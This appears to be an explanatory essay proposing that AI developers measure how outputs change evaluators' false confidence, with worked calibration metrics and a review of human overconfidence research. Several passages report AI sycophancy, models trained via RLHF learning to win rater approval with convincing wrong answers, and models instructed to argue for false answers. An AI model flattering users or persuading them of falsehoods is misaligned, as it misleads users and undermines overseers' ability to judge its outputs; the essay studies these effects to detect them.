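# Evaluators' false confidence as a measure of harm from persuasive AI outputs

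## The proposal to measure evaluators' confidence

Evaluators are people who judge whether an AI output is right. They include users deciding whether to believe what they read and people whom AI developers pay to make the same judgement. Developers usually assess an output by asking evaluators whether they approve of it, or by checking the answer against a key. They could also measure how the output changes an evaluator's confidence, meaning the probability the evaluator gives to an answer being correct. If an output makes evaluators more confident in their answers but no more often right, it has harmed them in a way that the other two methods can miss.

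For example, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people what vehicle a character called Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. The researchers chose such details because online text hardly mentions them, so language models tend to make them up. Some participants who asked the AI for help read that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, and that the car suits her practical and resourceful nature. Others got equally fluent answers naming an Alfa Romeo or a 1960 Fiat 600.

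One of the five experiments also asked people how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, after each of six such questions. With no money at stake, people without the AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People who could consult the AI reported an average of 75.9 and got 10% right. These were two different groups, so the experiment did not track changes in any one person's confidence. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the first group provides a fair baseline for how confident and accurate the second would have been without the AI.

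### Three things to record

The easiest way for the developer of that AI to find out how well it had done would be to ask people whether its answers look right. This measures approval, which is how often or how highly people rate an output as correct, good or preferred. Marcoccia and colleagues did not collect ratings, but people who are 76% sure of their answers after reading the AI's advice would probably have rated that advice well. Approval is appealing in large part because measuring it doesn't require an answer key.

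The developer could instead compare the AI's answers with known answers, which are correct answers established independently. This gives model accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Here it would have been close to zero, and the developer would have noticed the problem immediately. But model accuracy doesn't measure how the answers affect people. If everyone can see that an AI is always wrong, it does little harm. Even an AI that errs only once in a hundred answers can do considerable harm if people rely on that answer for something important.

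The remaining option is to record how confident people are with and without the AI, and to compare both figures with how often they are right. This comparison measures calibration. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the judgements they are 70% sure of prove correct. False confidence is confidence that exceeds the rate at which a person's judgements prove correct, and it shows up only over many judgements. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers should expect to get one wrong, so one confident error is not a sign of bad calibration. One person's belief in the Fiat therefore doesn't establish false confidence, but a group that is 76% sure and right only 10% of the time clearly has it.

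Measuring calibration takes more work than either alternative because it needs human participants, known answers and a baseline. The known answers matter most, because without them nobody can tell a justified rise in confidence from a harmful one. A persuasive output is one that raises belief in its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true, and being persuaded by a correct answer is not a problem.

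### Why approval can part from the truth

Approval matters more because developers train models on it as well as reporting it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This strengthens whatever earns good ratings, which includes correct answers but may also include wrong answers with convincing arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that approval rose after such training while correctness barely changed.

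An AI can earn approval through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even against the facts. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still answered 81.9% of questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or took its advice on their emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

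The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, so Naveed and Fain did not observe people preferring a wrong answer to a right one. People also did not rate the openly sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, and further flattery does not seem to have improved its ratings.

Sycophancy can also produce false confidence without much outright falsehood. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a perfectly rational user who has a hypothesis and asks an AI for examples. If the AI picks examples that fit the hypothesis and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world, each example makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth. The paper concludes that this can "manufacture certainty where there should be doubt" for a user who starts with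 a misconception. Because the harm comes from the examples the AI leaves out, a developer who checked the given examples one by one might find little to correct.

### Where the proposal comes from

No single paper appears to state the whole proposal, and it has no one author. Researchers in several fields have each supplied a part.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training, comes closest to stating this proposal. It defines a language model as calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions. Its example is a doctor who reads an AI-written clinical note and chooses a treatment based on it. If the model is unsure of the diagnosis but states one as certain, the doctor may confidently treat the wrong disease. If the note gives condition A a 60% chance and mentions B and C, the doctor can hedge. Band and colleagues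 trained a model to meet this definition by rewarding text that enabled a reader to give calibrated answers to related questions. The resulting model was much better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

This is a target for developers, though, not a measure of harm, because it concerns only readers' confidence after they see an output. The proposal also considers their confidence beforehand, since an output that makes an overconfident person slightly less overconfident has done some good, even if the person is still badly calibrated. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is closer to the proposal on this point. It argues that evaluations should record the direction and size of a change in belief as well as whether the user accepted the answer.

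Researchers use paid evaluators to study scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues link such results to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, which psychologists studied long before chatbots existed.

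### The argument in four premises

Put together, these strands make an argument with four premises.

1. Approval of AI outputs can rise while the outputs become no more correct.
2. A model's accuracy does not settle what people come to believe after reading its outputs.
3. AI outputs do worsen people's calibration in some conditions.
4. False confidence leads to harm, and researchers can measure it well enough to use.

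If all four are true, a developer who records only approval and model accuracy will overlook a harm that was there to be found.

The claim about approval is probably the easiest to accept, given how RLHF works. Critics can answer that the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only three to ten minutes per answer, so the remedy may be to give raters more time and information, without adding a new measure.

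The clearest evidence for the claim about accuracy comes from an experiment that held an AI's accuracy constant and varied how its output was presented. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They all practised with the same image classifier, which was right 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the classifier's accuracy. Another saw probabilities that matched its accuracy and so were mostly near 0 or 100%. A third group saw only its verdicts, without probabilities. The researchers then tested everyone without the AI. Only the group that had seen cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before, with a calibration error about a third lower.

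The wording of an output also affects people's confidence in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct from its explanation alone. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models in that study are now old, which points to the main worry about the premise. As models approach perfect accuracy, people who simply believe them will be right nearly every time, and accuracy will determine most of what matters.

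There is also evidence outside film trivia that AI outputs worsen calibration. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. They recorded each student's confidence before and after the conversation. On the last question, where the model always argued against the student's first answer, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Jones and colleagues treat zero confidence as a coin toss between the two options, so the students' average estimate of their chance of being right rose from about 60% to about 88%.

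Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult a chatbot on reasoning problems and secretly varied whether it was right. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using it raised confidence even when the answers were wrong. The effect may extend to how people see their own abilities. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received AI advice at random gained more confidence in themselves over the task than people who worked alone. That gain could be justified if the advice also made them more accurate. In the experiments with the most striking results, researchers arranged the AI's errors, so those experiments cannot show whether everyday use of an AI that is usually right improves or worsens calibration.

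The last premise combines two claims, and both are harder to establish. The film experiment gives a small financial example of harm. Some participants won ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither won nor lost if they declined to answer. People without the AI declined 21% of the time and were right 33% of the time. People with the AI declined 2% of the time and were right 17% of the time. At those rates, a person without the AI would lose about 7 cents over the six questions, and a person with it would lose about 38. The group with the AI was again far more confident (73.5 against 37.7), and people who think they know the answer have little reason to say "I don't know". Still, a sceptic can object that slider ratings may not reflect what people believe or what drives their choices, and that some participants may have copied the AI's answer while privately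 doubting it.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports recording calibration alongside developers' other measures, but not yet replacing them. A person who answers "fifty-fifty" to every two-option question can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing, and an AI that led people to answer this way would score well on calibration alone. The white blood cell experiment shows a mild version of this problem. The people whose calibration improved had mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities, and they improved no more than the other two groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones.

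## What false confidence is and how it is calculated

Good calibration alone doesn't show that a person knows anything, so researchers need more than one measure of how good someone's confidence is. Several come from weather forecasting, where forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. For each judgement, all the measures use the person's stated confidence, c, which runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

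Suppose three groups of evaluators judge the same 100 AI answers, 80 of which are correct. Group A gives every answer an 80% chance of being correct. Group B gives every answer a 95% chance. Group C gives the correct answers 95% and the wrong ones 20%. Group C's ratings are the most useful because anyone could use them to find the wrong answers, but Group C does not score best on every measure.

### Overconfidence

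The simplest measure subtracts accuracy from confidence:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers correct

Group A's overconfidence is 80 − 80 = 0 points, and Group B's is 95 − 80 = 15 points. A negative result means people are underconfident. In the film experiment, people without the AI were overconfident by 1.6 points and people with it by 65.9 points.

Unlike most measures of calibration, this one shows the direction of the error. But opposite errors cancel, which is why *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) calls measures based on overall averages crude. For example, Group C's ratings also average 80%, so its overconfidence is zero, even though the ratings are 5 points too low on every correct answer and 20 points too high on every wrong one.

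The result also depends on what counts as the judgement. An evaluator who gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct is in effect 80% confident that it is wrong. If researchers score evaluators' verdicts that answers are correct or wrong, Group C is right every time with a mean confidence of 92%, so the group is underconfident by 8 points. Scoring verdicts better fits the definition of false confidence, which concerns people's own judgements. The two methods give the same result for Groups A and B.

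### Calibration error

Researchers can stop most of the cancelling by sorting judgements into bins according to stated confidence, and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used a measure of this kind to show that the neural networks of the time were overconfident, and it works equally well for people:

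Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |sₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the total number of judgements, nₖ is the number in bin k, sₖ is the share of those that are correct, and cₖ is their mean confidence. Group A has one bin with no gap, so its calibration error is 0. Group B has one bin with a gap of 0.15, so its error is 0.15. Group C has two bins, and its error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Group A therefore has a lower calibration error than Group C, although it can't tell which answers are wrong.

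The choice of bins affects the result. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can still hide opposite errors. Narrow bins may contain only one or two judgements each. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Choosing bins is less of a problem with people than with machines, because people tend to state round numbers such as 70% or 80%, which form natural bins.

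A bigger problem is that luck inflates calibration error. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 80% to ten answers will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, and the formula counts either result as an error. Her calibration error will average about 0.10 through chance alone, and with 100 answers it will still average about 0.03. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a closely related measure has a bias of this kind, which becomes negligible only when there are many more judgements than bins. Experiments that ask each person six or ten questions therefore provide little information about any individual's calibration error. Signed overconfidence doesn't have this bias, since good and bad luck average out.

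### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In Group A, each correct answer adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, which gives an average of 0.16. Group B scores 0.1825 and Group C scores 0.01, so Group C now has by far the best score.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

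Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − sₖ)²
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (sₖ − s)²
- Uncertainty = s × (1 − s)

Each k now stands for one stated level of confidence, and s is the share of all answers that are correct. The calibration part resembles expected calibration error, but with squared gaps. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more across confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on s, and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three groups.

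Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to calculate the calibration part. It is the amount the score improves when we replace each stated confidence with the share of answers that were correct at that level. For Group B, replacing 95% with 80% lowers the score from 0.1825 to 0.16, so the calibration part is 0.0225.

Zhu and Ebert explain in their guidance on checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix poor calibration but can't improve resolution. Someone who knew about Group B's overconfidence could subtract 15 points from every rating and get Group A's ratings. No such adjustment could turn Group A's ratings into Group C's, because Group A's ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong.

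The uncertainty part can distort comparisons between Brier scores when people give their own answers instead of judging a fixed set. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. In the film experiment, the AI lowered the uncertainty part from 0.20 to 0.09, which improved the score, by making people wrong more consistently. Someone who always answers wrongly and gives each answer a 0% chance of being right would get a perfect Brier score. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking everyone for the probability of the same statements, such as "Monica drives a Toyota".

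### Why proper scoring rules reward honesty

Suppose an evaluator privately thinks that an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and wants the lowest Brier score she can get. If she reports 80%, her expected score is 0.16. If she reports 95% to look decisive, it is 0.1825, and if she reports 100%, it is 0.20. In general, a person who believes q and reports p has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

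Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes.

A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse one. Glenn Brier introduced his score in 1950 to stop dishonest forecasters from gaming their results (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Some experimenters now pay people according to proper rules for the same reason.

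Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If researchers averaged the gap between confidence and outcome without squaring it, the same evaluator would expect a score of 0.32 for an honest report of 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would improve the score. Expected calibration error isn't proper either. A member of Group C could reduce hers from 0.08 to zero by hiding what she knows and rating every answer 80%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same weakness in a simulation where half of all answers were correct. A method that gave every answer 50% had a calibration error of zero but a poor Brier score of 0.25.

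The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule:

Logarithmic score = average of −log₂(probability given to what turned out to be true)

A person who gives 50% to everything scores 1, and lower scores are again better. Group A scores 0.72, Group B 0.92 and Group C 0.12. This rule penalizes errors made with near certainty much more harshly than the Brier score does. One wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 to the total before averaging, and one given with 100% confidence makes the score infinite, which is awkward when the confidence slider goes up to 100%. This harshness also makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the answer key, as Lane notes, because a single wrong entry can ruin the score of someone who was rightly certain.

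### Discrimination

Resolution is one measure of discrimination, which is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A more common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. To calculate it, take every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer, and find how often the correct answer received the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

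AUROC = share of pairs where the correct answer has higher confidence + ½ × share of ties

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Groups A and B score 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and Group C scores 1.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (ratings) | 0 | 15 points | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.01 |
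| – calibration part | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.01 |
| – resolution part | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| – uncertainty part | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) recommends that researchers who study language models' own confidence prioritize discrimination over calibration. That advice doesn't fully apply to the confidence of people who read the models' outputs, because an AI that turned Group A into Group B would have made everyone 15 points too confident without changing AUROC.

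### False confidence and confident errors

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and someone believes each of its answers with 90% confidence. After 1,000 answers, that person will hold about 100 false beliefs. These are confident errors, but they are not evidence of false confidence, because the person is perfectly calibrated.

Researchers can't tell whether an evaluator is overconfident or well calibrated by looking only at errors. Suppose an evaluator is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. On the 100 wrong answers, confidence is 90% and accuracy is zero, which looks like 90 points of overconfidence, but the researcher created this gap by selecting only wrong answers. The evaluator was 10 points underconfident on the other 900, so average confidence across all 1,000 answers equals accuracy.

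Both Recchia and colleagues and Shaw and Nave found that people became more confident even in wrong answers. But people who consult a reliable source and can't tell when it is mistaken should become more confident in all of its answers. This rise therefore doesn't show false confidence unless people's overall confidence also exceeds their overall accuracy.

To tell whether people are overconfident, researchers need to measure their confidence in both right and wrong answers, and must know which answers are right. The answers should be wrong about as often as they are in ordinary use. Someone who is 90% confident in an AI's answers because 90% of them are usually right will look badly overconfident in an experiment where the researchers have made half the answers wrong.

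The set of questions also has to be large. If someone is 90% confident in each of 20 answers and gets 16 right, she may have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated person would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. If she is 90% confident in each of 200 answers and gets 160 right, the chance of such bad luck is less than one in 10,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Adding more people is therefore no substitute for adding more questions, because a thousand people who are all 90% sure of the same wrong answer may be repeating a single error.

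Statisticians also have a "false confidence theorem", but it concerns statistical inference and has nothing to do with persuasion. Balch, Martin and Ferson proved it in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017), while studying the risk of satellite collisions. When tracking data are poor, two satellites could pass each other at many different distances, few of which would mean a collision, so the calculated risk is always small. If the uncertainty about the distance is ten times the satellites' combined size, operators will calculate at least a 99.5% chance of safety even when the satellites are about to collide. The theorem shows that with any ordinary probability distribution over a continuous quantity, some false statement is almost certain to receive a high probability. Operators who were 99.5% sure of safety each time might even be well calibrated, since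 most close encounters end safely.

### Measuring change from a baseline

The measures so far describe people's confidence at one moment, but the proposal needs a comparison with a baseline. One option is to measure the same people twice:

Change = overconfidence after − overconfidence before

By this measure, the students' overconfidence in the experiment by Jones and colleagues rose from about 10 points to about 41 on the last question.

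A before-and-after comparison can blame the AI for changes that would have happened anyway. People may become more confident simply because they have thought about a question for longer. The alternative is to compare people who used the AI with people who did not, as the film experiment did. Random assignment makes this comparison fair on average, but in a small experiment one group may still start out more overconfident than the other. Combining the two comparisons deals with both problems:

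Difference of differences = (AI group after − AI group before) − (no-AI group after − no-AI group before)

For example, suppose two groups each answer 100 questions with 65% confidence and 60% accuracy, so both start 5 points overconfident. One group then consults an AI and reaches 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, so its overconfidence rises by 10 points, to 15. The other group spends the same time reconsidering without an AI and reaches 70% confidence and 62% accuracy, so its overconfidence rises by 3 points, to 8. The AI's effect is 10 − 3 = 7 points of added overconfidence.

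The AI in this example also raised accuracy by 20 points, compared with 2 for the other group, so most people would probably still want to use it. To capture this, researchers can also calculate the change in a proper score. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, with the help of people or AI models who argued for particular answers. The judges gave probabilities for two possible answers before hearing any arguments and again after each round. The researchers then calculated how much the judges had learned:

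Information gain = log₂(final probability of the correct answer / first probability of the correct answer)

Improvement in a judge's logarithmic score is measured in bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2. A judge who moves from 50% to 95% confidence in an answer gains 0.93 bits if it is correct and loses 3.32 bits if it is wrong. On average, judges gained 0.09 bits per round when two people argued for opposite answers, but only 0.01 bits when they heard from one person who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

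Information gain can be positive even when false confidence has grown, so neither measure can replace the other. If Group B had started at 50% on every answer, its members would have gained about 0.08 bits per answer on average while becoming 15 points overconfident. The difference of differences in signed overconfidence is the measure that best fits the proposal, because the proposal is about people becoming surer than they should be. Researchers should report it together with the changes in accuracy and in a proper score, which show whether people ended up better off overall.

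Researchers should also report the levels before and after. A rise of 20 points is an improvement if people started 20 points underconfident, but a serious problem if they started well calibrated. Researchers should be wary of expressing changes in a proper score as a percentage of the possible improvement, because Gneiting and Raftery show that scores of this kind are generally not proper, even when the original score is.

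### When measures disagree about two AIs

Suppose a developer wants to compare two AIs, and evaluators of each one judge 100 answers, 80 of them correct. Evaluators of the first AI assign a 90% probability of being correct to every correct answer and 10% to 15 of the wrong ones, but the AI's arguments leave them 99.9% sure that the other five wrong answers are correct. Evaluators of the second AI assign 70% to every correct answer and 30% to every wrong one. If both groups started from the same baseline, comparing their final figures ranks the AIs in the same order as comparing the changes from that baseline.

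| Measure | First AI | Second AI | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (verdicts) | −4.5 points | −30 points | First |
| Expected calibration error | 0.145 | 0.30 | First |
| Brier score | 0.059 | 0.09 | First |
| Logarithmic score | 0.64 | 0.51 | Second |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 | Second |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.999 | 0.30 | Second |

The last row shows the largest gap in any bin, a measure Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses. It matters here because neither AI leaves people overconfident on average. A developer who reported only mean overconfidence would miss the first AI's five persuasive errors, because most of the judgements in that average are slightly underconfident.

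Waghmare and Ziegel explain that even proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, and that the choice of score should depend on the application. The logarithmic score or the maximum calibration error is more appropriate if an error made with near certainty could lead someone to skip an important safety check. The Brier score makes more sense if the harm from an error grows more gradually with confidence.

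Measures can also disagree on real results. When GPT-4 supplied the arguments in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who heard from a single AI adviser were right 80% of the time, compared with 78% for judges who watched two AIs debate. The single adviser also did slightly better on the researchers' logarithmic score, which included a penalty for long discussions. But debate had a lower calibration error, 0.16 compared with 0.17 for the single adviser. These differences are too small to show that either method is better, but a developer who chose a measure after seeing the results could have favored either one. Developers should therefore choose their measure before they collect the data.

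## Overconfidence in human judgement

People who have never used an AI can also show false confidence on these measures. Psychologists have found it since at least the 1960s, and have argued for decades about how much of it their own methods create. Their work suggests why a persuasive output might make people too sure, and how experimenters could wrongly blame an AI for overconfidence that was already there.

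### What the calibration studies found

In a typical experiment, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982; first version 1976) reviewed dozens of such studies. People were overconfident on most tasks, and acted as if they could distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they could. They did even worse when estimating quantities, such as the population of Brazil. Ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

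Overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether drawings were by European or Asian children, an almost impossible task. People got 53% right and were 68% confident on average. On easy questions, which people get right more than about 80% of the time, they tend to be underconfident. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It is a problem for anyone who relies on human evaluators, because developers most need a check on an AI's answers when the questions are hard.

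Expertise doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Loftus and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Weather forecasters are the best-known exception, probably because they make predictions daily and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who asks a chatbot about history or medicine, by contrast, may never find out that the answer was wrong.

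### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three. Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as when people give ranges that are too narrow.

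Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate estimates, under a proper scoring rule.

| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
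| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes both errors reversed. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain or irrational. Suppose someone expects to score 5 on a quiz and afterwards has only a rough sense of how it went. She sensibly combines the two, giving a quarter of the weight to her original expectation. If she really scored 1, her estimate will on average be 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, which is too high. If she scored 9, it will be 8, which is too low. She knows less about other people's scores, so her estimates of those stay closer to 5.

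This theory doesn't explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants gave a probability for every possible score, and Moore and Healy used these to work out the range each person was about 90% sure of. Those ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time.

False confidence, as the proposal uses the term, combines overestimation and overprecision. It doesn't include overplacement, because it doesn't matter whether evaluators think they are better than other evaluators. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a precious stone overestimates her performance on that question and is also too certain of a belief. Moore and Healy consider this a flaw in experiments that ask about confidence one question at a time, because researchers can't tell the two apart. This matters less for measuring harm, because a person who acts on one wrong answer can suffer either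 way.

Researchers can't replace question-by-question confidence ratings with a single question at the end, such as "How many did you get right?", because people are often much less overconfident when they estimate their total. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report that encloses a draft paper with Dale Griffin, compares this to a person who thinks each of his beliefs is true but also thinks that some of them are false. An evaluator could know that an AI makes mistakes and still be too sure of every answer it gives.

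### More information, more confidence

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) is probably the early experiment that most resembles reading an AI's argument. Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates a case study of a real patient, "Joseph Kidd", in four parts. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the first part introduced Kidd as a 29-year-old war veteran who worked as a business assistant, and the later parts covered his childhood, his high school and college years, and his time in the army and afterwards.

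After each part, participants answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes. The case study didn't state the answers, so participants had to infer them from their impression of his personality. Each question had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 20% to 100%.

| Latest part read | Average confidence | Average accuracy | Overconfidence |
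|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 33.2% | 26.0% | 7.2 points |
| Childhood | 39.2% | 23.0% | 16.2 points |
| High school and college | 46.0% | 28.4% | 17.6 points |
| Army and later life | 52.8% | 27.8% | 25.0 points |

Confidence rose by almost 20 points, while accuracy rose by less than two, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The psychologists did no better than the students. People also changed fewer answers as they read more, from about 13 of the 25 after the second part to about eight after the fourth, so the later material seems mostly to have made them surer of answers they had already chosen.

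Because the questions stayed the same, their difficulty can't explain why overconfidence grew. But people may become surer of their answers just by answering the same questions four times. Oskamp also used only one patient's case and 25 questions, and details in other cases might help more. The experiment shows that extra material can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but not how often this happens.

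### Strength and weight of evidence

Griffin and Tversky offered an explanation for overconfidence in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme or impressive it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight is how much you can trust the writer. Griffin and Tversky argue that people respond mostly to strength and adjust too little for weight.

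They tested this with an imaginary coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, though nobody knows which side. Students saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the probability depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. Five heads in five spins is a surplus of five, which gives odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and a probability of 88%. Nineteen heads in 33 spins gives the same surplus and the same probability. Five heads out of five looks like stronger evidence, however, and in the 1990 draft the students' median answers were 92.5% for that sample and 60% for the larger one.

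Another experiment in Tversky's report shows that people also neglect how well the evidence fits the alternative hypothesis. Students judged how likely it was that a coin was of a type that landed heads 60% of the time, rather than of a second type. When the second type landed heads 50% of the time, ten heads in 12 spins made the first type 80% likely, and the students said 85%. When the second type landed heads 25% of the time, seven heads in 12 spins made the first type 95% likely, but the students said 65%. They seem to have considered how well the results fitted the first type, but hardly considered how badly the results fitted the second.

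The same thing may happen when people judge each other. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted both their own choices and the stranger's in a game where players could cooperate or betray each other. They were 84% confident about their own choices and right 81% of the time, but 83% confident about the stranger's and right only 68% of the time. People don't seem to lower their confidence enough when their impression of someone comes from a short conversation.

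### From strong evidence to persuasive outputs

Suppose an evaluator can't check an AI's answer and has to judge it by the argument that comes with it. The strength of this evidence is how convincing the argument seems, which depends partly on things the evaluator can see, such as fluent writing and relevant details. Its weight depends on how much more often the AI writes convincing arguments for right answers than for wrong ones. The evaluator can't easily judge this difference from a single output, and it may be small if the AI writes well.

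Suppose an AI gives 200 answers, half of them right, and writes convincing arguments for 90 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. An evaluator who believes every convincing argument will be right 90 times out of 170, or 53% of the time. But she may assume that wrong answers usually come with bad arguments, as they might if a struggling student had written them. If she thinks only 30 of the wrong answers would have convincing arguments, she will be 90 / (90 + 30) = 75% sure that an answer with a convincing argument is right. The arguments make her 25 points more confident but only 3 points more likely to be right.

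Persuasive writing is most dangerous on questions that the AI often gets wrong, because the evaluator is less overconfident when the AI is usually right. If 180 of the 200 answers are right and everything else stays the same, 91% of the convincing arguments support right answers, and the evaluator will be 96% sure. She misjudges the arguments just as badly as before, but she is only 5 percentage points overconfident.

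This is a prediction from Griffin and Tversky's experiments with coins and students, which did not test AI outputs. It fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. It also fits work by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), who found that people's confidence depends on the amount and strength of the evidence they can think of for their answer. Writing down reasons against the answer improved calibration, but writing down reasons for it did not. An AI that argues for one answer supplies only reasons for it. Thinking of objections doesn't reliably help, though. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some of the lawyers in their study to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals, and this didn't improve their calibration.

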